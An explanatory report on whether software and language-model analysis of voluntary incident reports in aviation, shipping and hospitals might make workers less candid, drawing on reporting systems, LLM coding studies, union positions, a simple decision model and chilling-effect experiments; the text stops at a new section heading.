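# Does automated text analysis of incident reports discourage candid safety reporting?

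## How voluntary safety reporting works and what software does with the reports

In voluntary safety reporting, workers such as pilots, nurses, train drivers and ships' crews describe the errors, hazards and close calls they meet on the job, to help prevent accidents. Strictly, a report is voluntary only if the worker could have chosen not to file it. Many reports concern near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The most informative part is usually the narrative, the free text in which reporters describe what happened in their own words.

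For decades, trained people read these narratives one at a time. Software now does a growing share of the work, using tools that range from keyword searches to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Automated text analysis means using software to sort, code, summarise or search narratives. It is already in practical use in aviation. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), the report of a Brussels forum with about 240 participants, lists safety reporting and incident analysis among the jobs that AI already supports.

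Workers who know that software will analyse their incident reports might leave out details or not report at all. This would be a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful, useful speech because they fear the consequences of being observed. The effect may not occur, and no published study appears to have measured reporting before and after automated analysis began, so most of the evidence comes from related settings. How well that evidence applies depends a good deal on what happens to a report after it is submitted.

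### Why organisations want reports of events nobody else saw

Accidents are too rare and often too atypical to be useful for statistics, but near misses are common. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter of computer scientist Chris Johnson's handbook on the subject, cites an analysis of 1.5 million incidents that found about 600 events without visible damage for every accident with a serious injury. A near miss also shows which safeguard worked, and others can learn from it if someone passes the lesson on. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington six weeks after another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the warning had not been shared outside the first crew's airline.

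Some of the most useful reports contain information that only the person reporting could provide. Johnson quotes one from a British train driver. When a signaller asks for a test stop to find out how slippery the rails are, this driver brakes from a reduced speed, so the test doesn't show how well the train brakes at normal speed. Because this causes no damage or injury, the railway is unlikely to learn of the habit unless the driver admits to it.

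In other cases everyone can see the event but only one person knows the cause. A pilot who landed with the wheels up explained that a new noise-cancelling headset had blocked the warning horn, and three people then confirmed this on the ground. An inspector looking at the damaged aircraft would have had little reason to test the headset.

In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* (2004), Linda Connell draws the same conclusion from NASA's experience running the US aviation reporting system. She attributes the value of the system's data to people's willingness to explain their own roles in what went wrong.

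### Candour, numbers and names

Candour means how fully and frankly a report tells what happened, including the reporter's own part. The number of reports does not measure it. The US aviation system offers limited relief from penalties to people who report, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, warns users of the database that some reporters may file to reduce their own culpability, though it adds that this is becoming the exception. Such a report adds to the total but can be vague about the details an analyst needs, so candour can fall while the count holds steady. A hospital could also lose half its trivial reports and keep all the frank ones, which would lower the count without reducing candour.

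Reporting schemes also differ in who learns the reporter's name. An open scheme shows it to everyone. In a confidential scheme, the recipient knows the name and promises not to reveal it. In an anonymous scheme, the recipient does not know who filed the report. People often use "confidential" and "anonymous" interchangeably, but the recipient of an anonymous report cannot call back with a question and has trouble telling a true account from a spurious one. Johnson also warns that an investigator who asks around a work group to check the story may expose the reporter.

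A confidential scheme can still contact the reporter with follow-up questions, but the worker must trust the scheme with their identity. Johnson describes how the British rail scheme CIRAS tries to earn that trust. Its investigators interview the reporter in person or by telephone, but never call the workplace. They return the original form and keep no copy. They enter a typed record, without identifying details, into a database that has no network connection. Managers receive only anonymised reports, every three months.

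De-identification means removing names and other details that would show who filed a report. Re-identification means working out afterwards who wrote the report or appears in it, and software may make this easier. A just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and intentional harm. Secondary use means using a report for a purpose other than the one the worker gave it for, such as discipline.

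### From the cockpit to the database

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the usual example of an independent recipient. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. According to NASA, ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976.

Suppose that a pilot taxiing at Los Angeles in heavy rain nearly turns onto a closed stretch of pavement because the painted X marking it as closed is hard to see. The pilot fills in a report form with a name and address on the top portion, called the identification strip. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Within five working days, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report and decide what kind of event it was and how much further work it needs. If other people reported the same event, the analysts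 combine the accounts into one record. One of them may phone the pilot to clear up a detail and add the answer to the record.

Every report gets a broad category, but only some go on to full analysis. For those, an analyst codes the event using the system's taxonomy, a fixed list of labels for things such as the type of anomaly. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter and send the identification strip back to the pilot, who keeps it as proof of having filed. After a final check of the coding, the de-identified record enters a database that anyone can search online, and staff destroy the paper and electronic originals, so the report is anonymous to later readers. Confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

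The system shares its lessons in several ways. A monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, prints excerpts from narratives, researchers study batches of reports on a single theme, and urgent hazards lead to an alert. The painted X comes from a real 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards but that bad weather could make the markings hard to identify, and promised to repaint the X larger and move it closer to the runway edge.

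Most reports no longer reach NASA directly from the person who wrote them. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew permission to collect the reports, NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Of these, 18,660 come through its own website, 240 on paper and 107,100 (85%) from airlines that pass on selected parts of reports their staff filed with them. The airline therefore receives most reports before NASA, the independent recipient, and can process the text by hand or by machine first.

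The same filing shows that NASA has not settled how far to automate its own processing of the reports. One of the 640 public comments recommended using LLMs to summarise them. Another warned that any automatic processing that "cannot guarantee anonymous reporting without traceability" would probably harm safety. NASA replied that it and the FAA are considering better processing techniques, subject to funding.

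### What the software does

Analysts have been trying out text analysis software on safety reports for at least two decades. *A Scoping Literature Review of Natural Language Processing* (Ricketts, Barry and colleagues, 2023) examined 61 papers from 2012 to 2022 and sorted them by aim. Most of the aims can be reduced to a few operations.

Classification puts a report into a category from a fixed list, much as the ASRS analyst does. It need not involve machine learning. One team wrote rules and a keyword dictionary by hand and used them to identify the causes and outcomes in construction injury reports with over 95% accuracy. Extraction pulls specific items from the text, such as the hazard, the cause or the consequence. Aviation researchers have applied both methods to the conduct of individuals. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which is part of this work,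 mentions a recent system that looks for specific categories of pilot failure in accident reports.

Grouping software doesn't need a list of categories. It puts reports with similar wording together and leaves people to decide what each group, or topic, is about. One study of fourteen years of ASRS narratives produced 200 topics, which a panel of safety experts reviewed and judged useful. Grouping can reveal a new kind of problem before anyone has created a code for it. But Ricketts and colleagues note that the topics from a similar technique lacked the detail needed to direct action, so an analyst still had to go back to the reports.

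Searching by meaning finds reports that describe the same thing in different words. *Kaona* (Paradis, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) presents a NASA tool that does this for aviation and railway narratives. The tool turns each narrative and the user's query into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the narratives closest to the query. The user can then select narratives for a chatbot to summarise and answer questions about.

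A conventional classifier needs many examples that experts have labelled by hand. An LLM can attempt the task from a written instruction, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few worked examples (few-shot). An organisation that cannot afford hand labelling can now have a backlog of narratives coded in bulk.

### Nineteen thousand near misses at sea

The US government's Safe Maritime Transportation System (SafeMTS) collects near-miss records from shipping companies. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025) describes how the programme began using LLMs to analyse them. Because companies submit the records, rather than individual seafarers, a deckhand's account goes to the employer first, and the confidentiality that the Bureau promises begins only when the company passes it on.

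Eight companies contributed reports, each in its own format. Some files had 16 columns and others 55, and the narrative column might be called "event description" or "details". The team mapped the files onto one structure and deleted a record as a duplicate only if its vessel, time and description all matched those of another record. That left 19,161 records of near misses and hazards from 2020 to 2024.

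Almost none of the records had a usable entry for cause. The companies had supplied a standard causal factor in 0.05% of records, and maritime experts working by hand had raised the figure to about 2%. It stayed that low because manual correction is slow. An expert correcting all 24 fields of a record got through about three records an hour, so the whole collection would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

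To test whether a model could do the coding, the team had experts label 200 randomly chosen records using drop-down lists and relying mainly on the narrative. The team treated the experts' labels as the correct answers and tried two models, Llama 3.2 and the much larger Maverick, with increasingly helpful instructions. During testing, it merged the 23 permitted causes into 11 groups because the models did better with fewer choices.

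| Model | What it received with the narrative | Records with at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | List of permitted causes | 46–53% |
| Llama 3.2 | Descriptions of each cause | 50–58% |
| Llama 3.2 | Descriptions, grouped causes, a few worked examples | 56–63% |
| Maverick | Task description, grouped causes | 69–79% |
| Maverick | Worked examples, grouped causes | 78–92% |
| Maverick | The same, plus the report's title and short description | 83–94% |

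The measure in the last column is lenient. If the experts found three causes and the model found one of them, the record counts as a success, even if the model added two causes that the experts had rejected. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics also reports accuracy above 80%, but it defines accuracy as the share of the experts' labels that the model recovered, so surplus labels do not lower it. It defines a third measure, precision, that would penalise surplus labels, but its comparison of the models gives no precision results. Ignoring surplus labels may be tolerable for an analyst counting causes across a fleet, but they are the errors that matter to the person in the story.

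Applied to the full collection, the model assigned at least one cause to 19,159 of the 19,161 records. The most common were "Procedural Issue", with 10,093 events, and "Equipment/Material Failure", with 9,844. "Mental Lapse" was third, at 28.2% of reports, or roughly 5,400 events. It is one of the merged groups and combines four causes that had been separate, "Carelessness", "Complacency/Laziness", "Distraction" and "Fatigue". An exhausted watchkeeper and one who was too lazy to check a gauge now receive the same code, though the exhaustion is at least partly a result of how the company staffs its ships.

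The Bureau of Transportation Statistics prints a sample narrative from the programme's guidance that best shows how such labels arise. Someone moving a chair on the bridge of a vessel accidentally bumps the switch that controls the watertight doors, and three doors in the engineering spaces begin to close. A local alarm and a 20-second delay warn the people there, but two of the doors cut through electrical extension cords running through them. The bridge has no alarm, only a small light beside each door symbol on the panel, so nobody there notices until the people below report it. The writer says the crew has put a temporary cover over the switch, and recommends a new procedure to lock out remote control of the doors whenever cables run through them.

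The software extracted five causes from this account. It coded the missing bridge alarm as "Poor/Insufficient Communications" and "Poor/Bad Design", the cables as "Poor Planning" and "Failure to Follow Procedure", and the bumped switch as "Carelessness".

The design label is fair because it captures the writer's main complaint. "Failure to Follow Procedure" fits less well because the writer is asking for a procedure to be written, although a closing remark that crews should always remove cables when work stops could refer to an existing rule. "Carelessness" depends on the detail that a chair bumped the switch. The writer says the bump was accidental, and a switch that a chair can set off is arguably another design fault. A less candid writer could have left out the chair, which would have deprived only the safety analyst of useful information.

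None of this shows that seafarers do leave such things out. The specimen does not describe a real crew's submission, and the project did not examine whether seafarers know about the labels or would write differently if they did. "Carelessness" and "Complacency/Laziness" were already on the list from which the human experts chose. The software extended the use of that vocabulary from one record in fifty to nearly all of them.

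The team ran the models only on its own machines, inside the Bureau's protected environment and under a federal law on confidential statistics, so no narrative went to an outside AI company. This guards against leaks but does not affect the content of the labels.

### Pilots' good decisions and hospitals' errors

The same kind of model can also look for what crews did well. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2025), Bryan Matthews ran Llama 3.1 over 254,126 ASRS narratives from 1988 to 2024. Matthews instructed the model to quote, without comment, any sentence showing that someone had anticipated a problem, monitored the situation, responded to it or learned from it. The model returned 146,517 examples of responding, 101,816 of learning, 48,359 of monitoring and only 244 of anticipating. Matthews then had it condense these examples into themes, which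 were as general as "Communicate Clearly" and "Double-check Procedures".

Matthews did not compare the model's choices with an expert's, so the study is more a demonstration than a measurement. It does show that the technology does not have to produce labels that assign blame, as SafeMTS's did. A narrative about a mistake usually also describes a recovery, and the instruction largely determines which of them the software picks out. Matthews describes ASRS reporting as anonymous, but it is confidential. Like the SafeMTS team, he used a model that runs on local hardware. He chose it with airlines in mind, since they do not allow their pilots' reports to leave the company.

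In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports* (2025), Denecke and Paula used Google's small Gemma-2 model on an ordinary laptop to process 10,063 reports from Switzerland's national hospital incident database. They checked 100 results by hand, with one author doing most of the checking. The model had extracted the event correctly in 92% of cases (90% in the body of the paper), the cause in 84% and the contributing factors in 72%. Because the sample was small, the last figure could easily be nine points too high or too low.

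In nine of the 100 reports, the model listed contributing factors where the text described none. One report consisted only of a statement that a patient had received oxycodone instead of Oxynorm, a different preparation, and the words "monitoring of the patient". The model gave the cause as human error and added two contributing factors, the lack of a double-check system and inadequate patient monitoring. The report doesn't mention double-checks, and the monitoring that the model listed as inadequate reads like a precaution the staff took to keep the patient safe.

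### Looking for patterns and going back to one report

The harm from an error of that kind depends on how people use the output. Some people use it to find patterns across many reports, as with Matthews's themes, the SafeMTS totals, and the topics drawn from fourteen years of ASRS narratives. No single report matters much for these uses. If the model wrongly assigns "inadequate patient monitoring" to one ward's report, a national tally changes by one, and nobody reading the tally can tell whose shift it was.

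Other uses involve following up on a single report, sometimes with the person who filed it. The ASRS analyst's telephone call is a long-standing and mostly welcome example. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics proposes a faster method, a shipboard app that would ask for missing details as soon as a seafarer enters a report. For an equipment failure, the app might ask whether a maintenance plan existed and whether the crew followed it. If the answer to either question is no, the next step is to contact "the relevant parties" and find out whether a misunderstanding or other human error was the cause. The aim is to fix the problem while memories are fresh, which may well work, but automatic questions about equipment can also lead to questions about a named crew member.

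The same tool can often serve both purposes. A search for reports of crews falling asleep on night approaches might support a study of rosters across the industry. Run on one airline's files, the same search might identify a single captain. Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation forum recognised this problem. They wanted organisations to define acceptable uses before introducing such tools, limit secondary use, and prevent AI outputs from being used inappropriately to discipline individuals. These points come from a discussion paper and are not binding.

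They also asked organisations to keep the original report beside any AI summary or code. In the watertight-door case, a manager who read only the codes would see carelessness on the bridge and not learn about the chair, the exposed switch and the missing alarm described in the report. But keeping the original can also make it possible to identify its author. NASA's analysts can telephone a reporter only until they return the identification strip and destroy the form. A company that holds its own crews' reports can go back to them for as long as it keeps the files, and can analyse them with later software.

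## Three answers: it discourages reporters, it helps them, or the protections decide

An employer that can reanalyse old reports with new software may learn more about safety, and also more about the people who wrote them. There are roughly three views on how this affects reporting. The first is that workers will become more guarded. The second is that they will submit more and better reports because someone will finally use them. The third is that who or what reads a report matters much less than the rules on who may act on its contents. Few people hold only one of these views, and the pilots' organisations draw on all three.

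### The case that it discourages reporters

A human analyst with a backlog reads some reports closely, skims others and forgets most of them. Workers who admit to a lapse benefit from this inattention, even if they never think about it, and software removes that benefit. A program can read every report in full, however old, and search them all for a phrase or match them against rosters and equipment records. It can also do this for a purpose nobody had in mind when the worker filed the report. A nurse who writes about giving a drug late while covering two wards is describing a staffing problem, but a manager who retrieves ten such reports from the same nurse for an appraisal may see them as evidence of poor performance.

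Matching reports with other records is already a research aim in aviation. *Extending the Wingspan of Data* (2024), an article in the magazine of the US Air Line Pilots Association, describes how a NASA team uses machine learning to look for hazards in pilots' written reports, recorded flight data and a growing number of other sources. In a companion piece, the union's safety chair, Steve Jangelis, lists fatigue reports and airlines' own risk assessments among the sources the industry has yet to include. Both pieces support the work on condition that the data is strongly protected. Even so, a pilot deciding whether to report flying tired could reasonably wonder what the airline will compare that report with.

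*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper published in December 2025 by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), sets out terms for such uses. Under the existing bargain it describes, pilots accept that airlines record and analyse their flights on the understanding that the data serve only safety monitoring and investigation, stay confidential and never support criminal, administrative or commercial action. The paper argues that training or refining an AI system is a new use, which the old consent does not cover. The two organisations therefore ask for "collective specific consent", in which the professionals agree as a group to a stated use, along with regulatory safeguards, periodic oversight and a share of any commercial value.

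The paper's main example is flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of data an aircraft records in flight, which limits what the paper can show about written reports. Pilots who distrust the analysis cannot withhold a flight recording, so the remedy has to be a collective agreement, but they can write less in a report without anyone noticing. The argument may therefore be stronger for written reports than for flight data, though ECA and IFALPA do not claim that pilots have begun to hold back. They accept that AI can find patterns in flight data that people would struggle to detect, but want experienced staff to make the final judgement because software may misattribute causes. Their demand for compensation is about ownership and has little to do with candour.

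*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) deals more directly with how people speak. Kirwan goes through a 48-item safety culture questionnaire and judges what would change for each item if an AI assistant joined a cockpit crew or a control room. An assistant that records everything could affect how people talk around it if its records were ever used as evidence against a controller. If managers had full access to those records, staff might regard the assistant as a "snitch", which would probably be "a deal-breaker for honest team-working". These are an expert's predictions about a device that is present throughout a shift. Software that reads only what workers choose to submit is less intrusive, but participants at the Flight Safety Foundation forum also listed the risk that staff would see AI-supported safety analysis as surveillance.

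In hospitals, distrust of incident reporting does not depend on AI. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review of research on incident reporting, found that nurses feared discipline, demotion, financial penalties and legal action, and that some felt uneasy about who else could see their reports. Many respondents to the survey *Patient safety incident reporting software* did not trust the software's anonymity. Those who think automated analysis discourages reporting would expect it to deepen these fears. But one could also infer that it would make little difference to people who already assume the wrong person will see their report, because they have little trust to lose.

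### The case that it helps reporters

The second answer, that automated analysis helps reporters, starts from the problem that reports are neglected. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* describes hospital staff who compile statistics by hand or print reports out to complete them, because the software is slow and lacks the functions they need. They are often unit managers with several other duties, and the study suggests AI as a possible remedy. According to *Patient safety incident reporting software*, reports also do not appear to reach the right handler, which lengthens the wait.

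Nurses interviewed for *The anatomy of safe surgical teams*, a study of Norwegian referral hospitals, said that a lack of feedback put them off writing new reports. Pierobon (2026) collected similar views from aviation in *Trusting the Process*. Antonio Cortés, a human factors consultant, warned that an organisation quickly destroys trust if it encourages reports before it can process and act on them. John Goglia, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gave the example of a major airline that requires first-line managers to answer any concern by the end of the shift, even if only to say that they have passed it to the safety committee.

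Software can supply some of the missing capacity. The NASA team writing for ALPA says that having experts vet each potential hazard, as happens now, can delay action by days, weeks or longer. *ICAO's Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency*, a US paper for the UN's aviation agency, makes the same point about a national programme to which more than 200 operators contribute data, and calls AI "the answer" to the growing volume. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics has already used language models to clear a backlog of uncoded maritime near-miss records. It aimed to give the companies that supply the data more in return without asking them for extra work.

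Automated analysis might also reduce the number of people who read each report. Where a nurse's own unit manager usually handles reports, a program that sent them straight to a safety department would remove the reader the nurse has most reason to fear. But if the hospital adds the software and keeps the manager in the process, the manager still reads each report and can now search the old ones too.

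AI could also make reports easier to file. Kirwan suggests that an AI assistant could pass crews' concerns directly to the safety department, reducing the burden of reporting, although people should still write the narrative. Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation forum thought AI-supported forms could increase reporting, especially where staff find it difficult. They wanted reporters to be able to change or reject the software's suggestions, and they warned against letting convenience reduce the quality of the narrative.

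This argument is weakest where it assumes that reading reports leads to responding to them. Cortés told Pierobon that employees lose faith when reports pile up without visible movement through the organisation's safety process, and coding the reports does not by itself produce that movement. The maritime project published its findings for the industry, but a deckhand whose account contributed to them will notice no benefit unless the shipping company changes something on board and explains why.

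### The case that the protections decide

The third camp argues that candor depends on what people may do with a report, since only people can suspend a pilot or report a nurse to a licensing board. On this view, a worker has more to fear from one human reader who can dismiss them than from any amount of software used by a body that cannot punish anyone. US aviation applied this principle long before language models, when it sent pilots' reports to NASA instead of the regulator.

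ALPA's recent position seems to fit here. Francis (2026), in *The Safety, Training, and Human Factors Loop*, reports on a union meeting in Las Vegas where First Officer James Norman spoke about AI and safety data. Francis writes that AI tools may help to identify emerging risks "while preserving confidentiality and human oversight", but that the sensitivity of safety data makes it complicated to balance trust and innovation in voluntary programmes. This short summary of a talk carries less weight than a formal policy, but it shows a pilots' union treating machine analysis as acceptable in principle. Jangelis had described the necessary conditions in ALPA's 2024 article. The airline programmes de-identify pilots' data and protect pilots from company punishment and regulatory enforcement.

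US regulators have recently changed how safety information is protected, but not whether people or software read it. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, describes an order of 28 October 2026 covering information that organisations share through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. Under the order, which the FAA proposed in its *Notice of Proposed Order* (2025), the agency will generally withhold this information when people request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA reasons that participants may be reluctant to share sensitive material that could later become public. *The FAA's Order 8000.82* applies the same legal protection to reports from airlines' safety action programmes. Both orders protect the information itself, so they would presumably work the same way whether an analyst or a program read it.

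IATA, the airlines' trade association, combines the two approaches. Its *AI webinar Feb 2026 Key Takeaways* (2026) describes a global incident database in which AI classifies, enriches and scores reports. The database relies for protection on de-identified records and its own confidentiality rule, rather than on keeping software away from the text.

Each protection shields reporters from only some of the people they might fear. The October order limits public disclosure, which does not protect a pilot worried about the airline's own managers. It also excludes information about possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse, and a worker describing a bad mistake may not be sure whether it counts as reckless. A representative of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told Pierobon that organisations need to make such boundaries predictable so that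 staff can anticipate fair treatment.

Goglia's view fits this camp's argument less well. He said that confidentiality is often less critical than organisations assume, since colleagues who know the operation can usually work out who filed a report. He thinks what matters is whether the organisation responds. If he is right, automated analysis exposes reporters only slightly more, and a stronger promise of secrecy would do little to reassure them. The second camp, which holds that the analysis helps reporters, would then have the strongest argument.

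### The reporter's decision as a sum

Cortés described the question that people ask themselves before they file: "Is this worth the effort, the exposure, and the emotional energy?" The EASA representative likewise spoke of effort against benefit. A simple model puts these considerations on one scale. A worker files a report if

b > c + p × L

Here b is the benefit the worker expects from filing, such as seeing a hazard fixed or having done a professional duty, and c is the effort of filing. The chance that the report will lead to harm for the worker is p, and L is the size of that harm, such as a reprimand, a lost job or the contempt of colleagues.

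In an invented example with arbitrary units, b is 10, c is 4, p is 0.01 and L is 400. The expected harm is 0.01 × 400 = 4, so filing leaves the worker 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 units better off, and the worker files. If the employer then announces automated analysis and the worker's estimate of p doubles to 0.02, the expected harm rises to 8. Filing would now leave the worker 2 units worse off, so the worker doesn't file.

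Two changes could make the balance positive again. If faster and better feedback adds 5 to the benefit, the balance becomes 15 − 4 − 8 = +3. If legal protection instead cuts the possible loss from 400 to 100, the expected harm falls to 2 and the balance becomes +4, even though p is still double its original value. Making the form easier could at most return the balance to its original +2, and only if reporting took no effort.

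In the model, the highest risk the worker will tolerate is (b − c) / L. This is initially 6 / 400, or 1.5%, so a worker who estimates the risk at 1% stops reporting if that estimate rises by more than half. Better feedback raises the limit to 2.75%, and the legal protection raises it to 6%.

The three answers differ over which of these terms changes most. People who expect discouragement think machine reading raises p, and perhaps L as well, since a file of ten linked reports can do more damage than one. People who expect it to help think b rises and c falls by more than enough to compensate. The third group thinks protection against punishment can change p × L so much that machine reading makes little noticeable difference. All three could be right about the direction in which their own term changes and still disagree about the total.

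*Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (2026) surveyed nurses about what would make them more likely to report contact with patients' blood or other fluids. Their answers give a rough idea of how workers rank the terms of reporting.

| Proposed change | Nurses who endorsed it | Term it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit no-blame policy | 59.1% | L |
| Anonymous or confidential reporting | 58.6% | p |
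| Assurance of no effect on appraisal | 57.3% | L |
| Feedback on what happened to the report | 55.2% | b |
| Shorter forms | 48.7% | c |

Protection ranks slightly above feedback, and effort ranks last. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, and the nurses were only saying what they would do in future. Needle injuries happen to the nurses themselves, so reporting one may be less self-incriminating than reporting a drug error. Only 4.3% of the nurses said nothing would change what they did.

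In practice, p is a belief, so software could make reporters much easier to trace without affecting reporting if nobody at work knew about it, and a false rumour that it traces them could suppress reporting. Cortés told Pierobon that staff may stop reporting because they think the employer punished a colleague for a report, even when the discipline had an unrelated cause, and that this belief spreads quickly among peers. The model also treats several dangers as one. A pilot may fear the airline, the regulator, the courts and fellow pilots to different degrees, and a measure that deals with one of these dangers leaves the others.

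### Filing the report but leaving out a sentence

Besides deciding whether to file a report, the worker decides how candid to be, sentence by sentence. The worker includes a sentence if the benefit it adds exceeds the effort of writing it plus the extra harm it might bring. In the watertight-door report, the worker is most likely to leave out the sentence that mentions the chair.

The same invented numbers show why a worker might leave such a sentence out. Suppose one sentence in a report admits the worker's own part and takes no noticeable effort to write. It accounts for 3 of the 10 points of benefit, because it explains the event, and for 0.7 of the 1 percentage point of risk, because a disciplinary manager would look for such an admission. Leaving it out lowers the benefit to 7 points and the risk to 0.3%.

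| Situation | Balance with the admission | Balance without it | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | +2 | +1.8 | Files the full report |
| Risk doubles | −2 | +0.6 | Files without the admission |
| Risk doubles, feedback adds 5 | +3 | +5.6 | Files without the admission |
| Risk doubles, loss cut to 100 | +4 | +2.4 | Files the full report |

When the risk doubles, the worker can file a less frank report instead of staying silent. The report still arrives, so counting reports does not show the loss of candor.

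Better feedback does not bring the admission back in this example, because the worker receives the extra 5 points with or without it. The admission now has an expected harm of 0.014 × 400 = 5.6 and a benefit of 3. Feedback would bring it back only if it raised that benefit above 5.6, as might happen if an analyst telephoned to ask why the mistake had seemed sensible at the time. Legal protection lowers the expected harm to 1.4, below the benefit of 3. The result could differ with other numbers, but there is a general reason to expect feedback to be less effective than legal protection at restoring admissions. Thanks and acknowledgement usually reward workers for filing a report, whether or not it includes the particular sentences that could harm them.

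### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how people react. If workers who know that software will read their reports write as freely as before, the first answer is wrong. If they hold back, it matters whether they would hold back as much from a human reader with the same powers. If they would, automation would add to the harm mainly by reading more reports and keeping them in use for longer.

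Another part is technical. De-identification keeps p low only while nobody can tell from the narrative who wrote it. A tool that could reliably identify authors would raise the real risk for everyone with a report already in the archive, including those who filed before such tools existed.

The second answer depends on whether reporters hear back sooner, or see more repairs, once software reads the reports. Faster coding is easy to demonstrate, but it doesn't mean that either has happened. For the third answer, the most useful evidence would come from places that changed their protections or their feedback while the same people kept reading the reports. The resulting change in reporting would show how much effect L and b can have on their own.

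## Do people say less when they know software is monitoring them?

Most of the evidence that monitoring makes people hold back comes from studies of ordinary internet users. Some are experiments, and others use records of what people read and searched for before and after they learned about government surveillance. The effects range from slight to substantial, and several studies found no effect.

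### How monitoring is supposed to make people hold back

Legal scholars developed the theory of chilling effects to explain why people avoid speech that the law allows. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) draws on two versions. In 1978, Frederick Schauer treated a chilling effect as a form of deterrence. Because the law and its enforcement are uncertain, people who fear punishment give up some lawful speech to be safe. Daniel Solove later extended the idea to surveillance and data gathering. He thought these could make people more cautious across a whole society, much as pollution spreads harm, even when no particular speaker is threatened.

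Schauer's version fits the model of a worker who weighs the benefit of reporting against the expected harm. A nurse who is unsure whether a shortcut counts as reckless has a reason to leave it out of the report. Solove's version fits less well, because people can gradually write more blandly without estimating any risk.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, use a three-step theory: people notice a monitoring practice through the news or personal experience, feel more watched, and respond by holding back lawful communication. In a shipping company, the first step might be an email announcing that a language model will code all near-miss reports. The last might be a seafarer leaving out of a report that a chair bumped a switch.

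The theory also allows for the opposite reaction. Some people who feel that a freedom is threatened deliberately use it, which psychologists call reactance.

### An experiment with 827 Swiss internet users

Festic and colleagues tested the theory on 827 people, a representative sample of German-speaking Swiss internet users. Every three days for six weeks, participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. At each of the 19 prompts, the notification and article had a 70% chance of mentioning data monitoring. For example, the abortion article without monitoring reported a new ban in some US states. The monitoring version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone could use the data in connection with the ban. Participants believed the study was about online news.

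After reading an article, participants took up to three tests of how freely they would communicate. Each person read both kinds of article on different days, so the researchers could compare the same person's results after each kind.

| What participants did | Effect of mentioning monitoring |
|---|---|
| Rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online | 0.17 points lower |
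| Said whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information on it and, if so, pasted in a link | Odds ratio 0.87 |
| Answered a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination, or declined to | Odds ratio 0.77 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the behaviour became less likely. If 80 in 100 people would normally answer the personal question, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.77 gives odds of 3.08, or about 75 people in 100. The same calculation for searching lowers 80 people to about 78. As for opinions, women's comfort was 0.36 points lower than men's, about twice the effect of mentioning monitoring.

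These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. They also varied from person to person. For opinions, Festic and colleagues estimate that individual effects ranged from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17, so a few people probably became more willing to speak.

The hardest result to interpret is that mentioning monitoring barely changed how watched participants felt, which is the middle step of the theory. It raised their average agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, while their comfort with sharing opinions fell four times as far. They may have felt so watched already that one more article made little difference to how they rated such sweeping statements, since the average was about 3.7 even without a mention of monitoring.

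The monitoring articles may also have discouraged discussion by showing readers that the subject had become legally risky. Someone who reads about women deleting their apps could say less for this reason, whether or not they feel watched. It could be just as hard to separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of perceived risk in a workplace. If a hospital introduced text analysis in the same month it suspended a nurse over a report, and frank reports then became rarer, people might blame the software for a decline that the suspension caused.

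Festic and colleagues also compared people with one another. Those who happened to see more monitoring articles were less comfortable searching overall, but the differences in sharing opinions and disclosing personal information were not statistically significant. The researchers take this to suggest that people react in the moment without necessarily changing their general behaviour.

The study's design is a simpler explanation. A typical participant saw monitoring in about 13 of the 19 prompts, few saw it in many more or fewer, and there was no group that saw none. Comparing people who saw 12 with people who saw 14 is a weak test of lasting effects. For opinions, the estimated difference between participants was larger than the one found within individuals, but far too imprecise to rely on.

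Participants also only rated their comfort with sharing an opinion and never had to post one, and people often do things that make them uncomfortable. The other two tests came closer to measuring behaviour. The personal question most resembled an admission in a safety report, and the effect there was larger than for searching. But participants lost nothing by declining to answer, and anyone who gave a false answer counted as comfortable.

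In follow-up discussions with 33 of the participants, most said their results matched how they behave in daily life. Some thought they had held back less in the study than they normally would, because they trusted the university running it. If they were right, the experiment underestimates how much people hold back when they distrust whoever holds the data.

### What people read and searched for after June 2013

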